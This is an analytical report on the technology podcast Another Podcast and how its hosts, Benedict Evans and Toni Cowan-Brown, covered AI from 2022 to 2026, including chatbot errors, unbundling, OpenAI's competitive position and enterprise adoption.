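# Another Podcast: Benedict Evans and Toni Cowan-Brown on AI

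## The podcast, its hosts and the record of what they said

*Another Podcast* is an irregularly released conversation show about technology, hosted by Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, and Toni Cowan-Brown, who works on technology, policy and politics. They started it in October 2020 and had released 104 episodes by 10 November 2026. For the first two years they discussed current topics in the industry, including app stores, streaming television, crypto and, often, online shopping. Since the beginning of 2025, every episode with a known subject has been at least partly about artificial intelligence.

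Evans is better known for his writing. His essays and newsletter columns tend to reach a conclusion, but on the podcast he and Cowan-Brown discuss much of the same material and present a lot of it as open questions. This may mean he is less sure of himself in speech than in print, though that conclusion is tentative because there is little written record of the show.

### The hosts

In October 2024, four years into the podcast, the hosts spent an episode on their own careers. In the episode notes, they trace Evans's path from consultant to analyst to running his own business, though "in essence, he's always been an analyst". Their standing description of the show lists his background as equity research (studying listed companies on behalf of investors), strategy and venture capital, and adds that he "owns lots of old phones". He worked in venture capital at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon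 Valley firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. When he returned to the firm's podcast for Evans and Torenberg's *AI Eats the World* (2025), it introduced him as a former partner.

Evans was podcasting long before this show. In *Podcast*, Evans (2013) reminded his readers of "Cubed", a weekly programme he made with two other technology analysts, Ben Bajarin and Ben Thompson. A few months later, by then at Andreessen Horowitz, he discussed with his colleague Zal Bilimoria, in *a16z podcast*, whether technology companies could upend television. He and Cowan-Brown returned to that question in 2022, in episodes on Netflix and on "TV after software".

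Evans now makes his living from analysis, speaking and consulting. On his home page, *What matters in tech?*, he says his weekly newsletter has close to 200,000 readers. Twice a year he publishes a long slide presentation on where the industry is going. In *Presentations*, he lists Alphabet, Amazon, L'Oréal, Swiss Re and Vodafone among the companies he has presented for. Some of the companies he discusses on the show have therefore also been his audience, and presumably his customers.

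Cowan-Brown's route was less direct. According to the same October 2024 notes, she went from policy to consultancy, and then from business-to-business sales to Formula 1. She has a second public career in motor racing. Sports Illustrated's *Toni Cowan-Brown On Challenging Norms In F1, Social Media's Influence* introduces her as co-host of the Red Bulletin's podcast "Ready For The Big Time: F1" and as an advocate for women in motorsport. In a companion piece, Sports Illustrated says she is known mainly from TikTok, where she is F1Toni, and that she runs a platform called Sunday Fangirls. Racing has come up on *Another Podcast* at least twice, in the careers episode and in August 2025, when half of a double episode was about why technology companies and Formula 1 find each other so attractive.

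The hosts say little about what each of them contributes. In their description, they write that they "might know some of the same things" but have different backgrounds and expertise, "or at least, we ask different questions". The notes almost never assign a question to one host and mostly use "we". Nothing in them shows that she handles regulation and he handles business models, as their careers might suggest.

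### How the show works

The hosts present the show as two friends talking, and say anyone looking for "another over-scripted and edited podcast" should look elsewhere. They don't claim that the show has no script or that the recordings are unedited. From early 2021 onwards, only four of the episodes with published notes had a guest. Three of those were in 2021: Jeremy White of WIRED UK on publishing; Lillian Li, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology; and Nicolas Roope, who founded an agency and a start-up, on creativity. Leonard Brody of the company Caravan came on in October 2023 to talk about consumer brands. None of the AI episodes had a guest.

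Most episodes of *Another Podcast* last between 17 and 45 minutes, and they have been getting shorter. The running times listed in the directory PlayPodcasts average 36 minutes for 2023 and 26 minutes for the nine identified episodes of 2026. The latest episode, on 10 November, ran for 17 minutes.

The hosts release episodes irregularly, with three in 15 days in March and April 2023 but none for more than four months between April and August 2025. They also return to earlier topics. Two weeks after Apple showed its Vision Pro headset in June 2023, they asked what Apple had built, what it was for, what it meant for Meta and why it cost $3,500. In February 2024, after buying one, they asked the same questions in nearly the same words.

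The hosts publish short show notes with each episode, and these consist largely of questions. Of the 32 episodes about AI whose notes are available, 26 have notes with at least one question, and some of these notes contain only questions. In two of the other six, the hosts write about having questions. In July 2024, for example, they wrote that they knew more about generative AI than before, "or at least, we have better questions".

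They were writing this way well before AI became their main subject. In late 2021 they introduced an episode on web3, a rebranding of crypto, as part of a running theme, "how to talk about X if you're not in the field". The first episode of 2022 was called "Asking the dumb questions". That spring they discussed the war in Ukraine, saying they would not pretend to know about Russia or geopolitics, and when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November they wondered what people outside both crypto and Wall Street could usefully say about it. They were bluntest about online advertising, asking where the money and power in it were moving and answering, "No, we don't know either." They followed up that episode by talking to White, who in their words knew "a little more about this space than we do", and followed up an earlier conversation about China in the same way by talking to Li.

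The hosts' questions seem to be preparation for claims specific enough to be proved wrong, rather than mere modesty or a way to fill time without committing to anything. In the notes to a 2022 episode on the metaverse, the hosts accepted that their forecasts could fail and reckoned that, in that case, they "might as well be wrong in specific ways". It seems fair to hold the AI episodes to the same standard.

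### The turn to AI

Four terms recur in the rest of this report. *Generative AI* means systems, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, that produce text, images or code on request. ChatGPT runs on a *large language model*, or LLM, which learns from very large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. *Platform shift* is Evans's term for a change, such as the arrival of the PC, the web or the smartphone, around which the industry builds a new generation of software. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, would be a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do.

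The last two matter because they diverge. In *Why AI Isn't What You Think*, a conversation on another show, The Knowledge Project, Evans said his base case was that AI is another platform shift, and that people will build new products on it for 10 or 15 years until something else comes along. Someone who expects AGI soon will think the smartphone is the wrong comparison.

The table counts an episode as being about AI if its title or notes make AI the main subject.

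| Year | Episodes | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | 35 | none of the last 17 |
| 2022 | 27 | 3 |
| 2023 | 18 | 11 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4, one of them shared with Formula 1 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 10 | 9, with one unidentified |

The yearly totals seem reasonably reliable. The podcast app Metacast numbers the episodes of *Another Podcast* by season, and its last numbers for 2022, 2023 and 2024 are 27, 18 and 10. It then skips from 10 to 12 at the start of 2025, but PlayPodcasts lists nothing between those two episodes, so the missing 11 is probably a slip. The figure for 2020 and 2021 is the running total minus the later years. The count of subjects excludes the podcast's first 18 episodes, but AI probably did not feature much in them. In July 2022 the hosts called an episode "Remember AI?" and said that AI had been everything five years earlier but attention had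 since moved on.

The unidentified episode is inferred from the episode counts. The podcast had 97 episodes after the one of 16 April 2026, and the hosts have since released six more with known titles, which makes 103. On 10 November, the directory radio.de gave a total of 104. It also listed the five newest episodes, which go back to 24 July. The last known episode before those is "The spring updates on AI" of 5 June, so the unidentified one came out between those two dates. Judging by the episodes around it, it was probably about AI.

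Some of the sorting is debatable. The count leaves out an August 2024 episode on Google's antitrust case, which also covered whether ChatGPT would change search. It includes an April 2023 episode about BuzzFeed News closing just as Reddit and Stack Overflow began to charge for training data, which could just as easily count as a media episode. Reclassifying these episodes would change a year's figure by one or two but not the overall pattern.

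The podcast used to cover subjects such as TikTok, Amazon's advertising business and chip design, and it became a show about AI mostly by dropping them. There were 24 episodes on subjects other than AI in 2022, seven in 2023, five in 2024 and half of one in 2025. The hosts also made more AI episodes in 2023 than in 2024 and 2025 put together, so the table does not show a steady rise in how much they had to say about AI. Total output fell to four episodes a year before picking up again in 2026, with AI still the only subject.

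Evans's presentations moved the same way at about the same time. He called the 2022 one "The New Gatekeepers", the 2023 one "AI and Everything Else", and every edition from 2024 to the spring of 2026 "AI eats the world". The newest, from November 2026, is "AI Questions". Four episodes, in December 2023, December 2024, November 2025 and June 2026, are explicitly about his current presentation at the time. The show's agenda therefore leans towards what Evans is already working on, whatever Cowan-Brown does with it in conversation.

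### What the written record can support

The full record of the show is the audio. No transcript appears to be freely available, although Metacast advertises transcripts and summaries of podcast episodes in its app. A reader has to piece together the hosts' arguments from several kinds of text, which vary in quality.

The show notes come first because the hosts publish them, but they are very short. The entire note for the 28-minute episode on Apple's headset announcement is "Apple does VR. We watched. We took pictures. We talk about it." One of the longest notes on AI, for a 26-minute episode in February 2026 about OpenAI's position, is about 70 words. Notes this short can show what an episode was about and how the hosts framed it, but not how the conversation went, who pushed back, or whether anyone changed their mind.

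Another problem with counting the hosts' questions is that they are better evidence of how the hosts like to present themselves than of how uncertain they are. A question is a good way to get someone to press play, and the hosts may well answer it firmly two minutes in. Sometimes the wording already contains the answer. In February 2026 they asked for "a more interesting answer than 'no, this won't kill SaaS'" (SaaS is software that companies rent over the internet), which implies they had more or less decided that AI won't kill it.

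Evans's columns are much fuller, and some closely match the episodes in subject. Benedict Evans (2026) published a newsletter column on AI deployment companies on 5 July, six weeks before an episode called "AI deployment". On 12 July Evans published "Most people aren't tool-builders", and an episode with almost the same title came out 12 days later. The notes to that episode restate the column's thesis, including its remark about AI changing thresholds. The column is therefore a fair guide to what Evans thought that month, but it does not show what the conversation added and contains nothing from Cowan-Brown. Using it to fill in the episode would assume that Evans said the same things in speech as in print, when the difference between the two is what one wants to measure.

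The written record preserves less of Cowan-Brown than of Evans. He has essays, columns, slides and interviews on other people's shows, some with transcripts, so readers can see how he speaks elsewhere. Her half of the AI conversations survives in the audio and in whatever part of the notes she wrote. The notes are unsigned, and when they name the hosts they refer to both in the third person, as in "Benedict publishes a big presentation".

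Summaries that software has generated from the audio are the least reliable source, though they are sometimes the only text that covers an episode in any detail. One of them misspells Cowan-Brown's name, which suggests that nobody checked it, and a mistake about who said what would be far harder to spot. Even routine directory text can be wrong. The PlayPodcasts overview of *Another Podcast* lists a "monthly cadence" for a show that released 27 episodes in one year and four in another, and gives a typical length of 35 to 60 minutes right before stating that most episodes run between 32 and 41. A machine summary can help locate a passage worth listening to, but it is poor grounds for attributing an opinion to either host.

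## From ChatGPT's launch to the search for uses, 2022 to 2024

Before ChatGPT came out, Evans and Cowan-Brown were already asking what generative AI was for. In July 2022, when the novelty was OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, they wrote in the notes to "Remember AI?" that tools like it "look cool, but what are they useful for?" That October, in "Wondering about generative AI", they suggested that generative AI might be as big a deal as the wave of machine learning that began around 2013 with ImageNet. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and five days later they repeated the comparison in an episode title, "ChatGPT and the Imagenet Moment".

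### The ImageNet comparison

ImageNet was a contest for computer vision researchers, and in about 2012 machine learning systems started doing very well at it. *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment* (Evans, 2022), published nine days after the episode, explains that this mattered because writing rules for telling a cat from a dog had never really worked. People can easily tell the animals apart but find it hard to describe how. With machine learning, programmers gave the computer a million pictures of each animal and it found the patterns.

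The early demonstrations of machine learning were impressive, but they were mostly about pictures, and it wasn't obvious what else it could do. It spread once people saw that many other problems also involved recognising patterns. For example, a company can train software to pick out the angry calls from a hundred million customer calls, which is too many to pay someone to listen to. By 2022, Evans wrote, every big company was using machine learning for things that looked nothing like the original demonstrations.

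Generative AI runs pattern recognition in reverse. Once a system has found a pattern, it can make something new that fits it. Evans therefore asked which tasks people could turn into pattern generation, and he expected the important ones to look nothing like a chatbot writing poems.

Evans worried that an answer could fit the pattern without being right. When he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it gave him a job at Bain, a company he had founded and some books. None of these were real, but they were typical of the careers of people like him. In January 2023 Evans and Cowan-Brown weighed this against the ImageNet comparison, saying that the system "makes things up" and "probably" doesn't understand what it is doing.

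How much this matters depends on the task. If someone asks for a scene from *Alien* in the style of Wes Anderson, a wrong hairstyle doesn't matter much. Evans pointed out that a contract or a piece of code can be "98% accurate" and still fail because of the other 2%. If each of a contract's 50 clauses has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

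The comparison with ImageNet is weak as a forecast because everyone who chose it in 2022 already knew that ImageNet had worked out. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa came out of the same wave of machine learning and also had good demonstrations, but people ended up using them mostly as speakers and kitchen timers. Evans mentioned that Amazon had just cut the Alexa team. The comparison is more useful as advice to look beyond demonstrations when guessing where a technology will end up.

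### Search, GPT-4 and a list of questions

The hosts started with search, making two episodes about it in a week in February 2023, "Generative search" and "ChatGPT versus Google". Microsoft was saying that generative AI would reset the search market and destroy Google's 60% operating margins, and Evans and Cowan-Brown replied, "Really?" Their doubt about Microsoft's claims held up well. By July 2024 Evans, in *The AI summer*, was calling Microsoft's attempt to add a chatbot to Bing, its search engine, "failed and forgotten". But the hosts were still asking in August 2024 whether ChatGPT would change search, after discussing in October 2023 whether LLMs might read the web's links on people's behalf.

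OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The hosts wondered what they could usefully ask about it "before everything changes again next week". In May, after episodes on copyright and on who pays for training data, they made "Working out AI questions". They wrote that they were starting to work out what to ask, but didn't list the questions in the notes. Evans's writing from later that year gives a fair idea of what they might have been: how big and expensive models would have to be, whether anyone could fix the errors, what the interface should look like, and whether there would be a few giant models or lots of small cheap ones. In *Unbundling AI*, Evans (2023) said he was most interested in the product, and that most people had stopped paying attention to the argument about AGI.

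### Why a chatbot might split into many products

Unbundling means splitting what one general product does into separate products for single tasks. Evans begins his case for it with what ChatGPT does well. People could ask Alexa anything, but it could answer only the questions that someone at Amazon had prepared for. It could give cricket scores because an engineer had built a module for them. ChatGPT will try to answer any question without needing a module for it.

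The difficulty is that the user now has to think of something to ask. Evans compared the empty chat box to an empty spreadsheet, which could also do almost anything. Microsoft fills Excel's opening screen with templates to help people start, and he thought each template could be the basis for a company. For example, a small business can manage its invoices in Excel, but it may prefer to buy QuickBooks.

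A spreadsheet also stays on the screen while its owner works on it. With a chatbot, the user sends a request, sees what comes back and tries again, which reminded Evans of playing Battleship. He saw learning to write better prompts as a return to the typed commands that computers required before they had windows and buttons. He argued that someone would eventually turn the good prompts back into buttons and sell them.

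In June 2024, Evans spent an hour filling in an online visa application for a trip to India, then asked ChatGPT what the process involved. He reported in *Building AI products* that most of the points in its answer were partly or completely wrong. Nothing on the screen had warned him that this was a bad question for a chatbot, and the answer was worded as confidently as a correct one. He could spot the mistakes only because he had just done the application himself. The same text might have been fine for a novelist who needed a believable scene about bureaucracy. A dedicated visa product could ask for the traveller's nationality and dates, apply rules that someone had checked, and use the model only to explain a confusing field.

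One good objection is that a company selling a few buttons on top of somebody else's model has little to protect it from competitors. Evans answered that everyone in technology builds on somebody else, and that nobody criticizes Snap for storing its data on Google's cloud. Another is that models may improve until a single one can do everything. He accepted that this could happen but said natural language might be the wrong interface even for an AGI.

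That second reply is the stronger part of his case because it doesn't depend on models making mistakes. But a good enough chatbot could ask the traveller about nationality and dates itself. Evans raised a version of this objection in April 2024, when he wondered whether AI could generate the buttons as well.

### The episodes beside the essay

The hosts made two episodes about unbundling in 2023, and the essay came out between them. Its web address has the date 5 October, and the programmer Simon Willison had quoted it on his blog by 17 October. Evans had already made part of the argument in July, in *AI and the automation of work*.

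| 2023 | Form | Position on unbundling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Essay | Evans expects buttons to replace prompt boxes, and thinks a new wave of unbundling at least as likely as LLMs absorbing existing apps |
| 17 August | Episode notes, "Unbundling ChatGPT" | The hosts ask what the product is and "How does this get unbundled?" |
| 5 October | Essay, *Unbundling AI* | Evans thinks single-purpose interfaces will "probably" win in many cases |
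| 22 October | Episode notes, "Bundling/Unbundling AI" | The hosts ask whether chatbots will become a general interface or split into single-purpose software |

In the essay, Evans turns the August questions into a hedged forecast. He adds comparisons with Alexa and Excel, and separates the scientific problem of errors from the problem of designing a product. He also drops the words "for us, today" from the hosts' August question about how ChatGPT was useful. These are differences from the August show notes, and the hosts may well have covered all of this in the 25-minute episode.

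The hosts took the October notes, which seem more open than the essay, almost word for word from the essay's introductory blurb. They left out only its last question, "What are the products?" The blurb survives in *Reckons*, a public collection of bookmarks. Evans also ends the essay itself with a question, so he poses questions in his writing as well as on the podcast. When the hosts asked in August how ChatGPT would split up, he had published much of his answer six weeks earlier.

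Evans also sometimes uses nearly identical wording in speech and print. In the Contagious interview *Benedict Evans*, he said ChatGPT had spread quickly because for users it was "just a website", a phrase he had used in the July essay.

More often, the episode came before the essay. The ImageNet episode came out nine days before its essay. In 2024, the episode "Looking for AI use-cases" came out 18 days before the essay of the same title, and "The AI summer" came out eight days before its essay. Evans may sometimes use the show to try out an argument before writing it up.

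### Companies look for a use

In December 2023 the hosts discussed Evans's annual presentation, *AI, and everything else* (Evans, 2023). It opened with Bill Gates naming ChatGPT as one of two revolutionary demonstrations he had seen in his life, followed by charts showing how completely AI had taken over conversation and start-ups in the technology industry. In a post of the same name, the technologist Ben Werdmuller (2023) was reassured that Evans had the same business questions as everybody else, but complained that the presentation left out ethical questions.

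The next episode, in January 2024, was "What's your AI strategy?" The hosts joked that everyone needed one because "there was an email from the CEO!" They had made the same joke about the metaverse in October 2022, when they asked whether companies needed to care and answered "Probably not." This time they asked how a big company works out what to do with a new technology, and how AI might differ from earlier platform shifts.

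Evans had given much of his answer in July 2023, when he argued that companies generally buy products rather than technology. He said a law firm needs security, version control and client privilege built around a model before the firm can use it. Start-ups typically raise money for 18 months at a time, while many large companies take 18 months to decide on a purchase.

In April the hosts asked how people find uses for a technology that is supposed to do everything, "and is that a crazy question?" In *Looking for AI use-cases*, Evans compared the technology with VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet. Accountants who saw it around 1980 realised they could do a week's work in an afternoon. A lawyer would have been impressed but had no use for it. Evans put himself in the lawyer's position because he didn't write code or need first drafts, and after 18 months of trying chatbots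 he had found no use that matched his own work. He thought someone would usually have to notice each problem, build a product for it and sell it. LLMs would then be like SQL, the language programmers use to query databases, which is part of thousands of products that people buy for other reasons.

ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, but by the summer, surveys that Evans cited showed that most people who had tried it had used it only once or twice or went back only every couple of weeks. Accenture had announced $300 million of generative AI work in 2023, spread over 300 projects, which at an average of $1 million each Evans took to be pilots. In a Morgan Stanley survey, 30% of chief information officers at large companies expected to deploy nothing before 2026. Evans concluded that a chatbot looks like a finished product but isn't one. He also allowed that use might be low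 because people needed more time or better models.

The second presentation episode, in December 2024, followed a talk Evans had given in Helsinki. In his slides, he summed up the survey data as "Huge interest, limited use so far".

### Errors, from 2022 to 2026

Evans made the error argument most fully in *Are better models better?* in January 2025. For some tasks, such as making pictures, a better model gives a better result. For others, such as drafting an email or suggesting ideas for dinner, the user can easily see and fix a mistake. But some answers are either right or wrong, and the user can't tell which without redoing the work. Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators there were in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT got it wrong, and still did after he gave it the document and told it where to look. He argued that a model more likely to be right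 would not have helped him, because he would still have had to check.

He also raised the best objection to his own test, that he was using a probabilistic tool for a job that needed a database. Early personal computers were worse than mainframes at what mainframes did, but that turned out not to matter much.

Nearly two years on, his examples from 2022 and 2023 are dated, and the picture of a chatbot as an intern whose work needs checking no longer fits the best results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis"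 (November 2026), using a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone who wants a recipe may not notice such progress. The researcher Colin Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, asked whether a model needs to settle mathematical conjectures to help with tacos.

Questions about voting rules are much closer to the one about elevator operators. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions to seven AI services before the November 2026 US midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A separate study, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), judged 29% of answers to general questions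 in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% potentially misleading in a way that mattered.

These results fit Evans's distinction fairly well. A computer can check a proof, so failed attempts do little harm, but a voter can check a chatbot's answer about a deadline only by looking the deadline up, which makes asking unnecessary. The results fit less well with his suggestion that errors are, as far as anyone knows, "a fundamental property of the technology". On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. This gap suggests that much depends on how each company builds its product, including where the chatbot looks for current information. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (Katie McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.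 Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

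## OpenAI, competition and adoption, 2025 to November 2026

In 2025 Evans and Cowan-Brown turned from what people could do with chatbots to how the companies selling them could beat one another. In the notes to an April episode, *Looking for AI strategies*, they wrote that the big technology companies' product strategies were "all pretty much the same", namely "Just build a better model!" In August they asked how "billion dollar chatbots" could stand out when all of them did the same thing in the same way.

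By 20 December the hosts had narrowed their subject to OpenAI. In the notes to Another Podcast's *How does OpenAI compete?*, they wrote that OpenAI had "all the mindshare" and 800 million weekly users, but that models "remain commodities". Commodity models are so alike that their makers can't charge more or keep users through quality alone. Platforms with their own ways of reaching customers were also "coming up fast". The hosts spent the rest of the notes asking how OpenAI will compete and how anyone can differentiate AI.

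Evans published a long essay, *How will OpenAI compete?*, on 19 February 2026. Nine days later the hosts returned to the subject in the Another Podcast episode *The end of the network effect*. The episode notes only outline the argument, so the steps below come from the essay.

### Why ChatGPT's lead may not last

In February, about half a dozen organisations had models of roughly equal ability, and they overtook each other every few weeks. OpenAI had no technology that the others lacked. It could buy specialised training data, such as spreadsheets from investment banks, but so could they. Computing infrastructure was very expensive, but several of them could afford it. Evans knew of no way for one company to build a lead that its rivals could never close.

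Windows had such a mechanism. Developers wrote for Windows because it had almost all the users, and people bought Windows PCs because almost all the software ran on them. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. One person's chats with ChatGPT do little for anyone else. ChatGPT can remember a user's earlier conversations, which makes leaving a nuisance, but Evans calls that stickiness rather than a network effect, and rivals can copy the feature.

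Most of ChatGPT's 800 to 900 million weekly users didn't seem very attached to it either. Only 5% paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans took this to mean that they used it "a couple of times a week at most", but someone who sent just under 1,000 messages averaged about 2.7 a day and could have used it every day. People who joined in the autumn also had only a few months to send messages. His better evidence was that even among American teenagers, far more used it a few times a week at most than used it several times a day.

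OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them the "capability gap". Evans thought this was a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacked clear product-market fit, meaning it didn't yet meet a need well enough to keep customers coming back. Willison quoted the passage on his blog a week later. In May 2025 Evans was still asking in print whether occasional use was "a time problem or a product problem". By February he was leaning towards a product problem. He accepted that better models might get people to use ChatGPT more, which OpenAI hoped to pay for with advertising, but thought it at least as likely that a chatbot was the wrong product for what they needed.

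When products look alike, companies compete on brand and distribution, and Google and Meta can put a chatbot in front of billions of people. Evans compared ChatGPT with Netscape, the early web browser that lost to Microsoft's. Browsers and chatbots both consist of an input box and an output box, and the last successful new ideas in browsers were tabs and merging search with the address bar. Microsoft's win turned out not to matter, because other companies built the products people wanted to use on the web. Evans expected much of the value in AI to come from products nobody had invented yet. OpenAI couldn't invent them all, and it was competing with every entrepreneur in Silicon Valley.

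### OpenAI's plan

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a plan for the company to be a platform for others to build on, supplying every layer from chips upwards. Its chief financial officer published a diagram of infrastructure spending as a virtuous circle. Evans objected that this isn't a flywheel if revenue only rises one for one with spending, because each turn of a flywheel makes the next one easier.

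OpenAI claimed commitments worth $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, when it had 1.9 gigawatts in use. Evans thought this might give it "a seat at the table" if AI developed like chip manufacturing, where the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years and the field has shrunk from dozens of companies to one, TSMC in Taiwan. But app developers build for Apple's iPhone rather than for TSMC, and *31 June 2026* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter from that May whose title is evidently a month out, put TSMC's annual profit at $56 billion and Apple's at more than double that. Evans also pointed to mobile networks, which carry over 1,500 times as much data as 15 years ago while their share prices have been flat for decades.

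OpenAI's best chance of a network effect was the ChatGPT account. If people used it to connect their shopping, travel and work software, each new service would make the account more useful, and each new user would give services more reason to support it. Evans agreed that this would be a network effect but doubted it would work. Services don't want to become a supplier that customers don't see. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, makes all its profit from showing ads, which an order placed inside ChatGPT would bypass. Developers could also support both OpenAI's standard and Google's, especially if AI wrote the code. This leaves OpenAI having to do everything better than its rivals every day, which Evans called an aspiration but "not a strategy".

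### The episodes and the essay

Evans answers most of the questions in the December notes in his essay. He writes that differentiating a chatbot may be no more possible than differentiating a browser. He also goes through OpenAI's plan for competing and finds no lasting advantage in it. The February notes still end with "What's the plan?", nine days after he had described and rejected it. Their wording matches the summary of the essay that Evans had published in *Benedict's Newsletter* (2026) on 22 February. He had used the question to introduce the essay, so it is weak evidence that he was any less sure in the recording.

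In the December notes, which at 40 words have no room for qualifications, the hosts state flatly that models are commodities. Evans is less certain in the essay, where he says only that "we have to presume" models will stay close for now. He says this could change if models keep learning from their users or if private data provides an advantage. In a footnote he adds that the industry might end up with a huge number of models of all sizes, some running free on people's own devices.

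### Anthropic and the coding boom

Evans gave Anthropic little space in the essay. Its Claude models often topped the benchmarks, but it had no consumer strategy and "close to zero consumer awareness". But it was already growing quickly by selling to businesses. Evans (2026), in *15 February 2026*, reported that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and by May it had reached $47 billion. Most of the new demand was for agentic coding, in which AI writes software over many steps with little supervision. Evans wrote at the end of May that agentic coding "really works and really has product-market fit". Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, had reached the same view of both companies a few days earlier.

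This is consistent with what Evans had said about ChatGPT's consumers, but harder to reconcile with his doubt that an AI lab would invent the next valuable product. The first big one, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came from a lab without Google's or Meta's distribution. He could reply that nobody planned it, since he described it as a side project that worked, "a bit like Gmail".

Anthropic's lead in models did not last either. In July Benedict Evans judged OpenAI's new models roughly level with Anthropic's, and OpenAI had also launched software much like Anthropic's Cowork. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which had fallen behind, were competitive again on price for performance. These developments fit the commodity argument, but the prices customers were paying, hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer, did not. Evans attributed the high prices to a temporary shortage of computing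 capacity. If he is right, they should fall as new data centres open, and the commodity argument can't be properly tested until then.

The 3 November episode was about Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public. According to the investor Tunguz, in *We Are All Junior Talent Now*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, and more than 11,900 customers each spending over $100,000 a year. These figures should convince the people Evans had mentioned in May, who were still trying to persuade themselves that the revenue was made up. In the episode notes, Evans and Cowan-Brown called the filing "a Rorschach test" and asked whether it had "any predictive value". Past revenue can't show how many of those customers would leave for an equally good model at half the price.

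OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. In February Evans linked to corporate spending data from the company Ramp that showed OpenAI flat since the previous summer while Anthropic surged, though he suspected the sample was skewed. OpenAI had put its 2025 revenue at about $20 billion. At the end of May Evans noted that it hadn't given a public number recently, "which speaks for itself", but that it had apparently just passed $30 billion a year, so it was still growing. Its revenue is also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full while OpenAI counts only its share.

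### Why handing out AI changes so little

Investors sold software shares heavily in early 2026, fearing that companies might stop buying software if AI could write it. The hosts took up the question that February in "AI and SaaS". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), Evans called it "delusional" to think that middle managers would build their own tools for paying invoices. He said a typical big American company has 350 to 450 separate SaaS applications, each doing something that people could do in Excel or by email. He thought writing the code was never the hard part. As he had argued in 2024, someone had to notice the problem and sell a solution.

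Evans and Cowan-Brown devoted a July episode to this, "Most people and companies aren't tool-builders". In an earlier column on the subject, Evans used the example of frame.io, which makes software for working on video. A project might have six video professionals and another 50 people, across four companies, who need to watch the footage and comment on particular frames. They used to manage with shared folders, spreadsheets and email. Today one of the editors could ask Claude for a better tool and have something working by lunchtime. But the editor would first have to see the emails as a problem that software could solve, and then know what the tool should do for a client who opens it twice a year. Someone would then have to get everybody else to use it, including people at other companies.

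Evans himself raised the counterexample that many departments run on a spreadsheet built by someone who left years ago. In *AI, tools and transformation*, in September, he accounted for such cases with a scale from improvised to institutionalised software. In his example, a firm hiring ten graduates a year can use email and a shared spreadsheet, while PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, needs a dedicated system with security, audits and someone responsible for it. AI might let the small firm keep its spreadsheet for longer, but at some size it will still have to switch. In the February interview, Evans had asked whether to improvise software or institutionalise it, and said he was thinking out loud.

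One weakness in the argument is its assumption that a person has to notice the problem. An AI system that could read a company's email and calendars might find 200 people wasting an hour a day on the same chore. Evans came close to this idea in the interview when he wondered what would happen if a company could analyse all its messages and meeting notes and "actually knew everything that was happening". He added that he might be completely wrong. Even with such a system, the company would have to get those 200 people to change how they work.

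The August episode, "AI deployment", was about what companies had done with AI. "Every big company deployed Copilot. Hmm," the hosts wrote, referring to Microsoft's AI assistant. In the September essay Evans says that a few employees use such tools a lot, more use them a couple of times a week, and many hardly touch them. He compares deploying them to giving everyone a PC and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983, which was worth doing but wasn't how a company made its invoice processing efficient.

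Companies therefore run pilots. About half of the pilots work, which Evans considers normal, but a company with hundreds of processes that has tried five or ten pilots has barely started. Consultants sell help with this, as do "deploycos", units that AI labs have set up to install their models inside other companies. Meanwhile, in the slides behind the June episode on his spring presentation, Evans (2026) showed American spending on building data centres, even without the computers inside, overtaking spending on offices.

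### Tasks, jobs and what the customer buys

In *What jobs are AI jobs?*, Evans and Cowan-Brown (2026) suggested in April that to judge whether a job is at risk, it was "probably better" to ask how the job would change, whether AI was doing the easy part or the hard part, and what the customers were really buying, rather than how much of the job AI could do. In an interview the following month, summarised by Lenny's Newsletter, Evans reduced this to "Is this a task or a job?"

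sceniusmag's *AI, and What the Job Was Never About* quotes a few sentences from the April conversation without saying which host is speaking. The speaker proposes comparing what the customer buys with what the technology changes, to find "the point of leverage", and adds that "we actually don't know what the job of most people is to do". The speaker often says "sort of" and "maybe", though confident people also talk this way.

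Evans's best example was a story he told Stratechery, which he had heard from a retired accountant. In the 1980s, auditors had to check that a big company's subsidiaries agreed about what they had paid each other. With 75 subsidiaries, there are 2,775 pairs to compare. The auditors laid 75 sheets of graph paper along one side of an empty meeting room and 75 down another, and spent three months filling in the floor. Computers now do this, yet there are more auditors than there were then. Presumably the client was paying for accounts it could trust rather than for the work on graph paper.

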